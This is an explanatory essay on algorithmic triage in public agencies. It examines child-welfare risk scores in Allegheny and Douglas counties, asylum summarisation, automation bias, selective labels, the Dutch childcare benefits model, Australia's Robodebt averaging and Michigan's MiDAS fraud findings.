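# Algorithmic triage in public agencies: hidden assumptions, officer deference and accountability

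## What algorithmic triage is and how a case passes through it

Algorithmic triage is the use of software to sort cases by priority, risk or complexity before or while an official decides them. The word triage comes from emergency medicine, where staff judge which patients need a doctor first. Public agencies sort reports of child abuse, visa applications, immigration enforcement files and requests for housing in a similar way. The software may give each case a number, put it in a group, recommend a next step or summarize a long file. The frontline officer handling the case, such as a caseworker, call screener, visa officer or police officer, usually still makes the formal decision.

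Agencies triage because they have more cases than their staff can examine closely. US child welfare agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 referrals, or reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, in 2024, according to the federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). Agencies screen some referrals in for investigation and screen the rest out, closing them without investigation. In the 46 states that reported both screened-in and screened-out referrals for 2023, agencies screened out 52.5%, according to the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA). Limited staffing does not explain all of these closures, since some referrals describe nothing that the law counts as maltreatment, but someone still has to read every referral to identify those.

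### Discretion before software

Officials rationed their attention long before they had software to help. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), the political scientist Michael Lipsky gave an early and lasting account of how they do it. His "street-level bureaucrats" are public employees who deal with citizens all day, have considerable independence in how they do so, and can change those citizens' lives. He began with police officers, teachers and lower court judges. His 1980 book added social workers, unemployment counsellors and some health workers, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's publisher's page, *Expanded, Thirtieth anniversary edition of Street-Level Bureaucracy*.

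Lipsky's argument starts from these employees' working conditions. They lack time, colleagues and information, they often face threats or challenges to their authority, and the public makes the contradictory demand that they treat everyone alike and also treat each case on its merits. They cope by developing simplifications, or mental shorthands for sizing people up, and routines, or habitual ways of getting through the work. A big-city judge with tens of thousands of cases a year sets bail without knowing much about the defendant. Police who cannot enforce every law all the time choose which to enforce. For the defendant or the suspect, these unwritten shortcuts have much the same force as written rules.

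Triage software enters offices that already work like this, and it moves some of the discretion to other people rather than removing it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of Canada's visa system, takes this point from earlier research. Some of the judgement a screener once exercised on the phone now belongs to whoever chose the data, wrote the conditions or decided which score counts as high.

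### One case, step by step

An invented case shows where those choices are made. A teacher phones a county's child protection hotline about an eight-year-old boy. He has come to school hungry all week, and he told her nobody was home last night. The call screener, who has other calls waiting, types in the allegation and whatever names, birth dates and address the teacher can supply.

The software first searches the county's databases for the boy and the adults in his household, and links the records that seem to belong to them: a benefit claim, an earlier report that another screener closed, and the record of a night the father spent in jail. It matches records by names and dates, so it can attach a stranger's record to the family or miss one that is theirs. An empty field may mean that nothing happened, or that something happened in a place that sends no data to the county.

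Next, a statistical model scores the case. The county's developers fitted the model to several years of past reports. They wanted to predict serious harm to a child, but much harm stays hidden, so they chose a target, or outcome to predict, that the county does record. The target is whether a court removed the child from home within two years. It is also a proxy, because it stands in for what the agency cares about and cannot observe. The model gives the boy's case a score of 17 out of 20. Strictly, the score estimates how likely he is to be removed, which depends on what caseworkers and judges do as well as on what happens in the home.

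Managers have set a threshold of 16, the score at which the agency treats a case differently. Here that means the report goes to the top of the queue and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it. A report about another family, with a score of 5, drops behind it and may wait until tomorrow, though no one has yet decided anything about either family.

The screener now sees the number, perhaps with a coloured bar and a few lines from the file. She also knows things the model does not use, such as how the teacher described the boy's mother. She can screen the report in or out. A decision that differs from the tool's recommendation is an override.

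Finally, the agency records the outcome. If an investigator visits and opens a case, that record may raise the family's score the next time someone calls about them, and the developers may use it to update the model. If the screener closes the report, no one investigates, so the agency has no finding that could show whether she was right. The agency therefore adds records fastest on the families it already watches.

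### Rules, predictions and summaries

The invented county has a predictive tool, software that uses patterns in past records to estimate the chance of a future or hidden outcome. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, built a real one for its child protection hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines how the hotline's call screeners used the tool's scores.

A rule-based tool applies conditions that people wrote, rather than patterns learned from past outcomes. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has one called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which selects immigration files that meet set conditions and lists them in priority order for staff, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator. Such rules still rest on assumptions. Someone judged that a given condition should move a file up the list, and that judgement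 may be no better tested than the assumptions in a learned model.

Some tools mix the two. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a public explanation by Canada's immigration department (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, or IRCC), describes a tool for applications to extend a visit. It combines rules that officers devised with rules that machine learning produced from earlier files. Both kinds are if-then rules that staff can read and check before use, but reading a learned rule does not show whether the past decisions behind it were sound.

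A more recent kind of tool uses a language model to summarise case material. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document for the official who will decide the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials who used the tool in pilots reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. Specialists checked every summary before officials used it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. In *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the tool went into operation in late April 2026.

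A summary belongs with triage, even though it does not rank cases, because it steers an officer's attention towards some passages in a file and away from others. According to a legal opinion reported in 2026 by EIN, an immigration law information service, the Home Office's tools differ from ordinary indexing because they "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". An officer knows that a score has been added to the evidence, but a summary reads like the evidence itself and does not show what it has left out.

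### "A human decides"

Agencies usually say that the tool only prioritises cases and a person decides them. IRCC says its triage tools sort applications into bins for officers "without making any decisions or recommendations on the application". The Home Office told a freedom of information requester that in IPIC the "final decision always rests with the caseworker", according to the ICO notice. Norris called the asylum summaries "an aid to case working" and added that officials must still read all the evidence.

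The description is useful because it tells staff that they remain responsible and reassures applicants that no computer will refuse them. It also has legal weight, because data protection law in the UK and the EU puts extra conditions on significant decisions that software takes alone. Lawyers therefore ask whether a case had meaningful human involvement, which means that a reviewer had the authority, information and time to change the result. A person who clicks "accept" on a screen may have none of these.

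Even where the description is accurate, the order of a queue can change what happens to people, most plainly by making some of them wait longer. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the Canadian minister, acknowledges that technology may bring some applicants a decision sooner. Applicants outside the routine group wait for an officer. Das and colleagues compared the department's impact assessment with discussions among applicants on Reddit, and concluded that delay and uncertainty had consequences of their own which the assessment did not adequately capture. People who post about their visas on a forum are probably not typical applicants, so this is evidence that such harm occurs but weak evidence of how common it is.

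The order of cases matters more when an agency cannot help everyone. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, calculate people's chances of getting help under strict ranking, in which an agency serves everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, until the budget runs out. Everyone in the categories above that point gets help. In the category where the budget runs out, a person's chance is the number of places left divided by the number of people in the category. People in lower categories have no chance of getting help.

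Suppose 100 people need housing, 35 places are available, and a tool puts 20 people in the top category, 30 in the middle and 50 at the bottom. The top 20 all get a place. The other 15 places go to the middle 30, who each have a one in two chance, and the bottom 50 get nothing. If ten more people then enter the top category, only five places remain for the middle group, and their chance falls to one in six even though their needs and scores haven't changed.

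Moon and Guha consider an alternative, which gives each category a fixed share of the budget. With the original 100 people and shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the chances become about 88%, 35% and 14%. Every category gets something, but some people in the top one now miss out. Neither scheme is neutral, because choosing between them determines who bears the shortage, and an agency makes that choice before any officer opens a file. Moon and Guha also show that under strict ranking, the relative gap between social groups can grow without limit as resources shrink, even if the agency treats everybody within a category alike.

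Sorting can also influence the officer's judgement. Officers manually review all of the eligibility criteria for a "complex" application, while the tool approves eligibility for a routine one. The same weakness may therefore be more likely to be noticed in a complex application. An officer may also take the "complex" label as a hint that the application should be refused. The IRCC briefing note says that training teaches officers not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason for refusal, which suggests that the inference is easy to make.

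The claim that a human decides leaves open what the officer and the affected person cannot see, and whether the officer corrects the algorithm's errors. The affected person often sees very little. IRCC keeps its rules internal to prevent fraud, and the ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold parts of IPIC's user guides because people could use them to keep their own cases at low priority. The officer sees more, but may be unable to tell that a linked record belongs to someone else, or what outcome a score of 17 predicts.

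### What officers do with the output

It is hard to observe whether officers correct a tool, because an officer who agrees with it may simply have reached the same view. Deference is narrower than agreement and means following a tool's output where one's own judgement would have differed. It can be justified, because statistical forecasts are often more accurate than human ones. One review of 136 studies of health and behaviour put the average advantage at 10%. If the boy's score reflects a serious earlier incident that the screener had no time to look up, she is right to let it change her mind.

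Automation bias is the harmful form, in which people follow a tool despite available evidence that it is wrong. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong flag, as when the screener sends an investigator because of a score based on another man's jail record, even though the mismatched birth date is clearly visible. An omission error is failing to act because the tool raised no flag, as when she closes an alarming report because its score is 3.

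In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who had only their instruments. On six other occasions, the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the wrong recommendation an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though they knew that the instruments were always right and the aid was not.

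The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who had it also did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. A tool can therefore improve average performance and still cause errors that would not have occurred without it. However, the participants were undergraduates doing a joystick task, and a child protection report, unlike that task, has no gauge that is always right.

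People also err in the other direction, discounting a tool's output even where it would improve the decision. This is called algorithm aversion. For example, a screener who remembers one absurd score may ignore later scores that are good. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast how well real business students had done, and then to choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine a cash bonus. Participants who had first seen 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results were less likely to choose the model than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

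Which tendency is stronger depends on the setting. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* points to the type of task and the level of automation. It also cites findings that complex work and time pressure may increase overreliance, while having to answer publicly for decisions reduces it. Hotline screeners face all three conditions, so theory alone does not predict what they will do.

Selective adherence means following a tool mainly when it confirms what the officer already believes, including stereotypes. Lipsky described something similar that involved no software, the police habit of treating penitent offenders leniently and disrespectful ones harshly. A screener might accept high scores for families she already distrusts and override them for families who seem respectable to her. Her override rate could then look reasonable even though most of her overrides favored families she was inclined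 to believe.

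## What official records leave out and what a risk score predicts

Whether a screener is right to follow a risk score depends on what the score measures. Developers decide most of that before any call comes in, when they choose which records the model uses and what it predicts. The published methods for two US child protection tools show these choices in detail. One tool is for Allegheny County and the other is for Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology developed both.

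### Allegheny County: two targets, then one

Allegheny County's unusually broad data warehouse joins records from child protection, jails, benefits and health services. Screeners could already look people up in it, but they had little time, and the county could not ensure that they weighed what they found consistently. A father's recent arrest might influence one decision and go unnoticed in the next, according to Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016, weighs the same records the same way every time.

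The first version drew on earlier child protection referrals and foster placements, bookings in the county jail, juvenile probation, welfare programmes such as food stamps, behavioural health services and diagnoses, and the poverty rate of the family's postcode area. The developers used these data to build more than 800 variables covering everyone named in a referral, such as the number of referrals in the past 548 days. They kept the 112 that best helped predict the targets.

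Two models each predicted a different outcome. The placement model estimated the chance that a child whose referral the county had screened in would enter foster care within two years. The re-referral model estimated the chance that a child whose referral the county had screened out would be reported again within two years. The screener saw only the higher of the two scores.

Both targets, placement and re-referral, are proxies, and the developers considered alternatives. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are unambiguous, but in almost five years of referrals only 21 children had suffered either more than 50 days after a call, too few to fit a model. The developers also considered investigators' findings that maltreatment had occurred, but such a finding had no very meaningful definition for the county's most common class of referral. Placement and re-referral were frequent, and the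 county recorded them.

The re-referral target was used for more than two years, until November 2018, so a family could score high largely because people kept phoning about it. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain why the second version dropped it. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, which produces a high score even when the child is in little danger. Referral is also the stage at which Black children are most overrepresented. Screeners did not recognise the high-scoring cases as needing investigation, and the re-referral scores added nothing to the placement scores when the team compared both with hospital records of injuries.

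The second version also uses the caller's allegation, which the first left out even though screeners had long relied mainly on it.

### Douglas County: a score without the allegation

The Douglas County Decision Aide, introduced in February 2019, predicts only whether a child will be removed from home within 24 months of a referral if the county screens the referral in. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) lists 460 predictors. Of these, 218 concern public benefits, 155 child welfare history, 51 the age and sex of the people involved, and 10 active cases. The remaining 26 describe the current referral, but only by counting people and their roles, such as the number of alleged victims.

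The model is a lasso regression, a form of logistic regression. Logistic regression gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted predictors and converts the total into a probability. With hundreds of predictors, some will match the past outcomes by coincidence, and an ordinary regression gives weight to those too. The lasso discourages this by charging for every weight. It chooses the weights b₁ to b₄₆₀ that make the following sum as small as possible:

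prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₆₀|)

If λ is zero, large weights carry no penalty. As λ rises, a predictor has to reduce the error by more to keep a nonzero weight, and the weights of weak predictors fall to exactly zero. The developers tried a range of values for λ and kept the one that performed best. A rival method that combines many decision trees was more accurate, but they preferred the lasso because it was easier to run and interpret.

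Because the score leaves out the current allegation, two households with the same members and the same history get the same score even if one report is about a broken arm and the other is about a messy kitchen. Staff training made this explicit. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied a similar tool in another Colorado county, which omits the allegation because the text of new referrals never reaches the state servers where the model runs. They note that a child with no history may therefore get a low score when the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate, while a child with a long history may get a high score when the new allegation does not legally amount to maltreatment.

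This design can be defended because the screening team already has the allegation, and a score built from history adds information the team might otherwise miss. But the design works only if the team remembers that the score doesn't account for the allegation itself.

### Contact with the state and gaps in the file

Nearly every input to these tools records some dealing with government, so the models treat contact with the state as a sign of risk. In the tool that Grimon and Mills studied, most of the predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection. Such contact depends partly on the family and partly on how closely other people watch it. For example, a mother who receives food stamps and gets drug treatment through the county appears in two databases, while a mother with the same addiction who pays a private clinic may appear in neither.

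Removing a sensitive input does not necessarily remove the information it carried. Allegheny's second version no longer uses benefit records, but only because their format had changed. It still considers the area's poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. The first Allegheny placement model ranked a child who was later removed from home above one who was not 77% of the time with race as a predictor and 76% without it. Other variables probably carried most of the information race could add. Douglas County's developers took out 41 race-related predictors, so the model cannot use race directly, but it can still use records that differ by race.

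Missing data can create the opposite error. In the second version of Allegheny's model, a variable is set to zero if the data needed to calculate it are missing. For many kinds of data, a second variable marks the gap, so the model can give "unknown" a separate weight. Without that marker, an unknown history and a clean one are both recorded as zero. The marker also works only when the database can detect that data are missing. The jail variables count months in the Allegheny County Jail, so a year in a prison in another state counts as zero months. State law also requires the county to delete some older referrals, which can make a family appear to have no history.

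In Douglas County the gaps come mainly from how the county matches records. It links a person to past records only if first name, last name, Social Security number and date of birth all match perfectly. If a caller doesn't know the stepfather's birthday, the tool may score the household without his past records. This may be rare, because the developers judged the county's method very accurate after comparing it with a more flexible one on 8,117 people. They suggested only some extra rules, which the county adopted. The tool also has no criminal justice data on parents (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*), so a parent's conviction for violence doesn't change the score unless it also led to a child welfare record.

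Software faults can also produce false zeros. For a time, Allegheny's live database queries returned zeros for people who had records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses this fault to study how screeners reacted to wrong scores.

### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Caseworkers and judges usually remove a child because they think the child is in danger, so the developers chose removal as a target. But a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home, and a badly hurt child whom nobody investigates is never counted.

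In their 2017 report, Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that to measure underlying risk, an agency would have to receive referrals, act on none of them, and record which children came to harm over the next two years. No child protection agency could do this, although researchers who predict hospital readmissions can get close by studying patients who had no follow-up care. The risk factors in the available data therefore reflect both real danger and the effects of past screening decisions, as the developers acknowledge.

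Statisticians call this the selective labels problem: the outcome is known only for cases on which somebody acted. A small calculation shows what it does. Take two groups of 1,000 families, with one child each. In both groups, 10% of the children suffer harm, so there are 100 harmed children in each. The agency investigates 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. Suppose for now that it picks families without regard to whether there is harm, and that investigators recognise harm whenever they meet it. They find 60 harmed children in the first group and 30 in the second. Courts remove half of them, which makes 30 removals in one group and 15 in the other:

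- first group: 10% × 60% × 50% = 3%
- second group: 10% × 30% × 50% = 1.5%

A model fitted to these records would predict removals correctly and would score the first group as twice as risky, although children in both groups are equally likely to suffer harm. More data would not help, because records on a million families would show the same two removal rates. Deleting the group label would not help much if another input, such as benefit receipt, shows who belongs to which group.

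The developers address this by using only cases that the agency screened in. For Allegheny's second version, they had 82,211 records, one for each child on each referral, and built the model from the 45,801 whose referrals the county had investigated. This works in the example, where the first group has 30 removals among 600 investigated families and the second has 15 among 300, so both rates are 5%.

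Measuring removals only among investigated families works in the example because the agency picks families at random, which real screeners try not to do. Suppose they send someone to the second group only when a report sounds alarming, and their 300 visits reach 60 of the 100 harmed children instead of 30. If courts again remove half, the removal rate among investigated families is 10%, against 5% in the first group, so the second group now looks twice as risky. The direction of the error depends on how screeners chose families, and nobody can tell that from the records because nobody knows what happened in the homes that weren't visited. The remedy also doesn't correct for decisions made after an investigation, so if courts remove children more readily from one group than from another, the model will reproduce the difference.

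According to Allegheny County's own figures, 13% of the children it screened in entered foster care within two years of a referral, compared with 5% of those it screened out. Screeners may have been good at spotting danger, or an investigation may make removal more likely because it puts a caseworker in the house. The percentages are consistent with either explanation.

### Old cases, new families

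Using a predictive tool also means assuming that new families will resemble past ones. If the tool predicts outcomes over two years, its data are old from the start, because developers have to wait that long to learn how each case turned out. Allegheny's second version replaced the first in November 2018, but the newest referral used to build it dated from July 2014. Between those dates, Pennsylvania expanded the group of people who must report suspected abuse and changed its definitions of maltreatment, and referrals rose. The developers also had to discard most of the behavioural health variables because health services had changed how they classified diagnoses.

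The Douglas model was trained on data from the Denver area and neighbouring Larimer County. Douglas itself has a poverty rate of 3.7% and a median household income of about $109,000. Eiermann and colleagues write that the training data excluded Douglas, whereas the developers list it among the counties they used. In either case, the model mostly reflects how other counties treated their own families.

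Closed case files can also contain information that is missing when a new call comes in. By the time a case is closed, an investigator may have added the names of other adults in the home. A model trained on that file has to score new calls when the other adults in the home may still be unknown. The developers used time stamps to screen out such late information where they could, and tested the tool again on live data.

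They also set up alarms for changes in the data. One goes off if the 100-day average of a predictor stays more than three standard deviations from its old level for 30 days. They acknowledge that this can miss some errors. If half the people in the data are men and half are women, and someone accidentally swaps the two codes, the averages will not change, but the predictions will get worse. This monitoring is also poorly suited to detecting a change in the meaning of the target. If a county decides to keep more families together and support them at home, the families who call may look the same as before even though the old removal rates no longer apply.

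### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model with many of the same weaknesses, but a high score put applicants under suspicion instead of prompting a visit from a social worker. The authority subsidises childcare for about 583,000 households. It pays before it checks, so it has to choose which applications to examine. From 2013 it used what it called a risk classification model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs from official documents.

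The model had several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points, and the points added up to a score. Its developers had compared past applications that officials considered correct with ones they considered incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model also adjusted itself over time without anyone reprogramming it. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review.

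The model was meant to predict which applications were inaccurate, and the tax authority maintained that it did not check for fraud. But the official reviewing an application could label it fraudulent, and the authority accused parents of fraud over errors as small as a missing signature or a late payment of their share of the fees. Selective labels may have made this worse. If officials had checked some groups more closely in the past, they would have found more of those groups' mistakes, and the model would have given similar applicants higher risk scores.

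One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not Dutch got higher scores. The government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because separating Dutch citizens from everyone else is a distinction by nationality, even though the model did not distinguish a Ghanaian from a German.

Nationality had some bearing on entitlement, because foreign applicants must live in the country lawfully and the legal basis for their residence depends partly on their nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, nevertheless found the indicator unlawful in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), because the tax authority could have managed with a less intrusive use of personal data. It also found the indicator discriminatory, because the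 difference in treatment had no objective justification. The tax authority had assured the regulator in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Two years later, the director of its benefits division admitted that this assurance had been incomplete.

The minister responsible, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), accepted the regulator's conclusions. The Dutch trade publication Nextens reported that the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its privacy violations in the affair.

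The official who reviewed a family's flagged file received no information about why it had scored high, and so could not discount the citizenship points or go straight to the item that looked wrong. Someone who searches a whole file for an unspecified fault has a good chance of finding a small one, which then seems to prove the model right.

Staff also treated nationality as grounds for suspicion without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Removing nationality from the model would not have ended that practice.

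The wider scandal, in which the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of it. The model helped determine whom officials examined. Harsh recovery rules then made mistakes expensive by requiring parents to repay large sums at once.

### Can a crude proxy still find children in danger?

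A score trained on a flawed target can still be useful. If removal and harm occur together often enough, a model that predicts removals will also rank children by their risk of harm. Developers can test that ranking against records the agency did not create.

The Allegheny team linked its data to the children's hospital in Pittsburgh, which treats most of the county's children. It compared the odds of hospital visits, meaning the chance of a visit divided by the chance of no visit. After a referral that the tool's second version would have classed as high-risk, the odds of a visit for an injury were 1.73 times those after other referrals. For injuries classed as abusive, the ratio was 1.46. The team used cancer as a control because maltreatment should not cause it, and found a ratio of 1.23, too uncertain to distinguish from no difference. Vaithianathan and colleagues concluded that the tool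 picks out abuse-related injuries specifically.

The breakdown by race makes that conclusion less secure. Among children who were not Black, the cancer ratio was 1.68 (95% interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly above the ratio of 1.60 for abusive injuries in the same group. This result may be due to chance, or the score may partly track poor health or how often families use this hospital.

Grimon and Mills had a better test because they used statewide hospital records that the developers had never seen. They looked at children who had been randomly assigned to have their scores hidden from workers, so the scores could not have changed what happened to them. They combined six kinds of hospital visit, including visits for injuries, self-harm or assault, and emergencies that earlier care might have prevented. Children with higher scores had more of these visits, and the pattern held across racial,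 income and gender groups. The study is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan helps to lead. Hospital visits are also only proxies, since damp housing can trigger an asthma attack in a well-loved child. Still, the study is strong evidence that past records help predict future harm, even without the current allegation.

Douglas County's old cases support the same conclusion. Before the tool existed, screeners closed more than 40% of the cases that it would later have given the top score of 20. Within two years, 27% of the children in those closed cases were back in the system and had been removed from their homes. Screeners had also investigated 46% of the children with a score of 1, of whom 0.3% were later removed. Across all the counties in the developers' data, about 31% of the children who died or nearly died had earlier scored 19 or 20, a range meant for the riskiest tenth.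 The 31% figure somewhat overstates how well the tool performs, because the developers used each child's highest earlier score, and a child with many referrals has more chances to score high.

In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) draw on two years of observation at a child welfare agency to argue that administrative records are too uncertain to give reliable predictions, and that software should support caseworkers' reasoning instead. The hospital evidence counts against the strongest version of this view, since scores that were mostly noise would not track injuries so consistently. Their doubt is more persuasive for individual families. In tests of the second version of Allegheny's tool, about 55% of the cases with the highest possible score ended in removal within two years, so even at that score the prediction was wrong in almost half of cases.

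The scores may also predict harm less well for some children than for others. In Allegheny, the odds ratio for injuries was 1.89 for children who were not Black and 1.41 for Black children. In the data from the Denver area and Larimer County behind the Douglas tool, children who scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to later die or nearly die from maltreatment. For Black children the figure was 1.4, but there were so few cases that the true value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.9. Yet at any given score, Black children and other children in the Denver data were removed at similar rates. A tool can therefore predict removals equally well for two groups but predict danger less well for one of them, as we would expect if agencies had removed Black children for reasons less closely tied to harm. The numbers are too small to establish that this happened in these counties, but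 Vaithianathan and colleagues advised Douglas County to warn its screeners that the link between score and severe harm varies between racial groups.

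## How matching rules produce false debts and fraud findings

The Dutch childcare benefits model learned from past cases, but rules people write can work just as badly. The best-documented examples come from data matching, in which an agency looks for differences between two sets of records about the same person, such as the income a claimant declared and the income her employer reported to the tax office. Matching finds under-reporting that nobody would notice by reading either record alone. It goes wrong when the agency treats a difference as proof of overpayment or fraud.

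### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the country's welfare payments, began a debt recovery scheme later known as Robodebt. It continued under several official names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the department's successor.

The law based a person's benefit on what she earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total that each employer had paid her and the period it covered, which the employer could report as the whole financial year. To compare the two, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period.

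Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit. She correctly declares that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software calculates:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

She now appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she declared zero. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Her real income entitled her to the full A$600, so she owes nothing. But an income of A$1,000 would have reduced her benefit by A$400, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200, and a 10% penalty raises the demand to A$5,720.

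Averaging also understates her pay in the 13 fortnights when she worked, but this doesn't offset the overstatement in the other fortnights, because she received no benefit while working.

The method would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount all year, or if her employer had reported the exact dates of the job. Assuming steady pay is reasonable for many full-time workers but not for people on benefits, who often claim because their earnings have changed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, gives the example of students in his article for The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Their academic year doesn't match the tax year, so a summer job or a first job after graduation can easily produce a false debt.

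### Who had to disprove the debt

DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if that did not explain the difference, required more exact figures from the employer. This account comes from the overview of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Robodebt replaced this procedure with a plan for 866,857 reviews of three past financial years, most to be done online without staff.

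The claimant, rather than an officer, now had to account for the discrepancy. She was sent a letter telling her to explain it online, and if she did not reply or could not document her answer, the software averaged her income. She might need payslips from five years earlier, although DHS had told people on its website to keep them for only six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. Former claimants had often moved house and never saw the letter.

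People who responded could also end up with a false debt. Some logged on and confirmed their annual income because the total was correct, without any warning that the software would then spread it across fortnights when they hadn't worked. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

Employers' pay records would have settled many of these cases, and DHS could legally demand them. But the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. DHS deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters and told officers to direct people to the website. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, so even claimants who reached an officer could not say which step was wrong.

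Frontline workers anonymously told the Royal Commission that they had known the debt recovery was illegal, according to *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023). After a scheme collapses, people may remember their doubts as firmer than they were. But *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an objection from 2014, when Tenille Collins, a DHS assistant director, was uneasy that the proposal was going forward untested.

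### How the rule survived

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the Department of Human Services would not change how it assessed income.

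Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts on appeal because average income cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. DHS corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same kind of debt were unlikely to learn of them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that the debts it raised were accurate, given the information available.

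Officials defended averaging as a last resort for people who had been given a chance to supply better figures. This defence has some merit, because claimants who hide income should not gain by ignoring letters. But only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, and many of the rest may never have received or understood the letter. Even if a person is hiding income, their failure to reply does not show how much they earned in a given fortnight. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income.

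The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Some of these people had probably been overpaid. Nobody knows how many, because DHS had not collected the fortnightly figures needed to work this out.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four others of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development.

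Understanding the flaw in averaging takes no more than division by 26, so technical complexity does not explain why the practice lasted four years. Officials kept the rule, and the legal doubts about it, out of the documents that ministers and the public relied on. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind compliance measures and make the rules of automated systems available to independent experts.

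### MiDAS: from quarterly wages to fraud

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar calculation to identify fraud and impose penalties through its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported work by the week. The agency spread the quarterly wages over the whole quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefit appeared to be working while she claimed. The system flagged any discrepancy, however small, as fraud and gave the claimant ten days to respond, according to an advocacy group cited in Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). In many cases the software then issued the fraud finding itself.

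Fraud requires intent, and neither set of records contained information about intent. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $10,000 in total. The state also seized wages and tax refunds. The penalties and interest it collected went into a fund that grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

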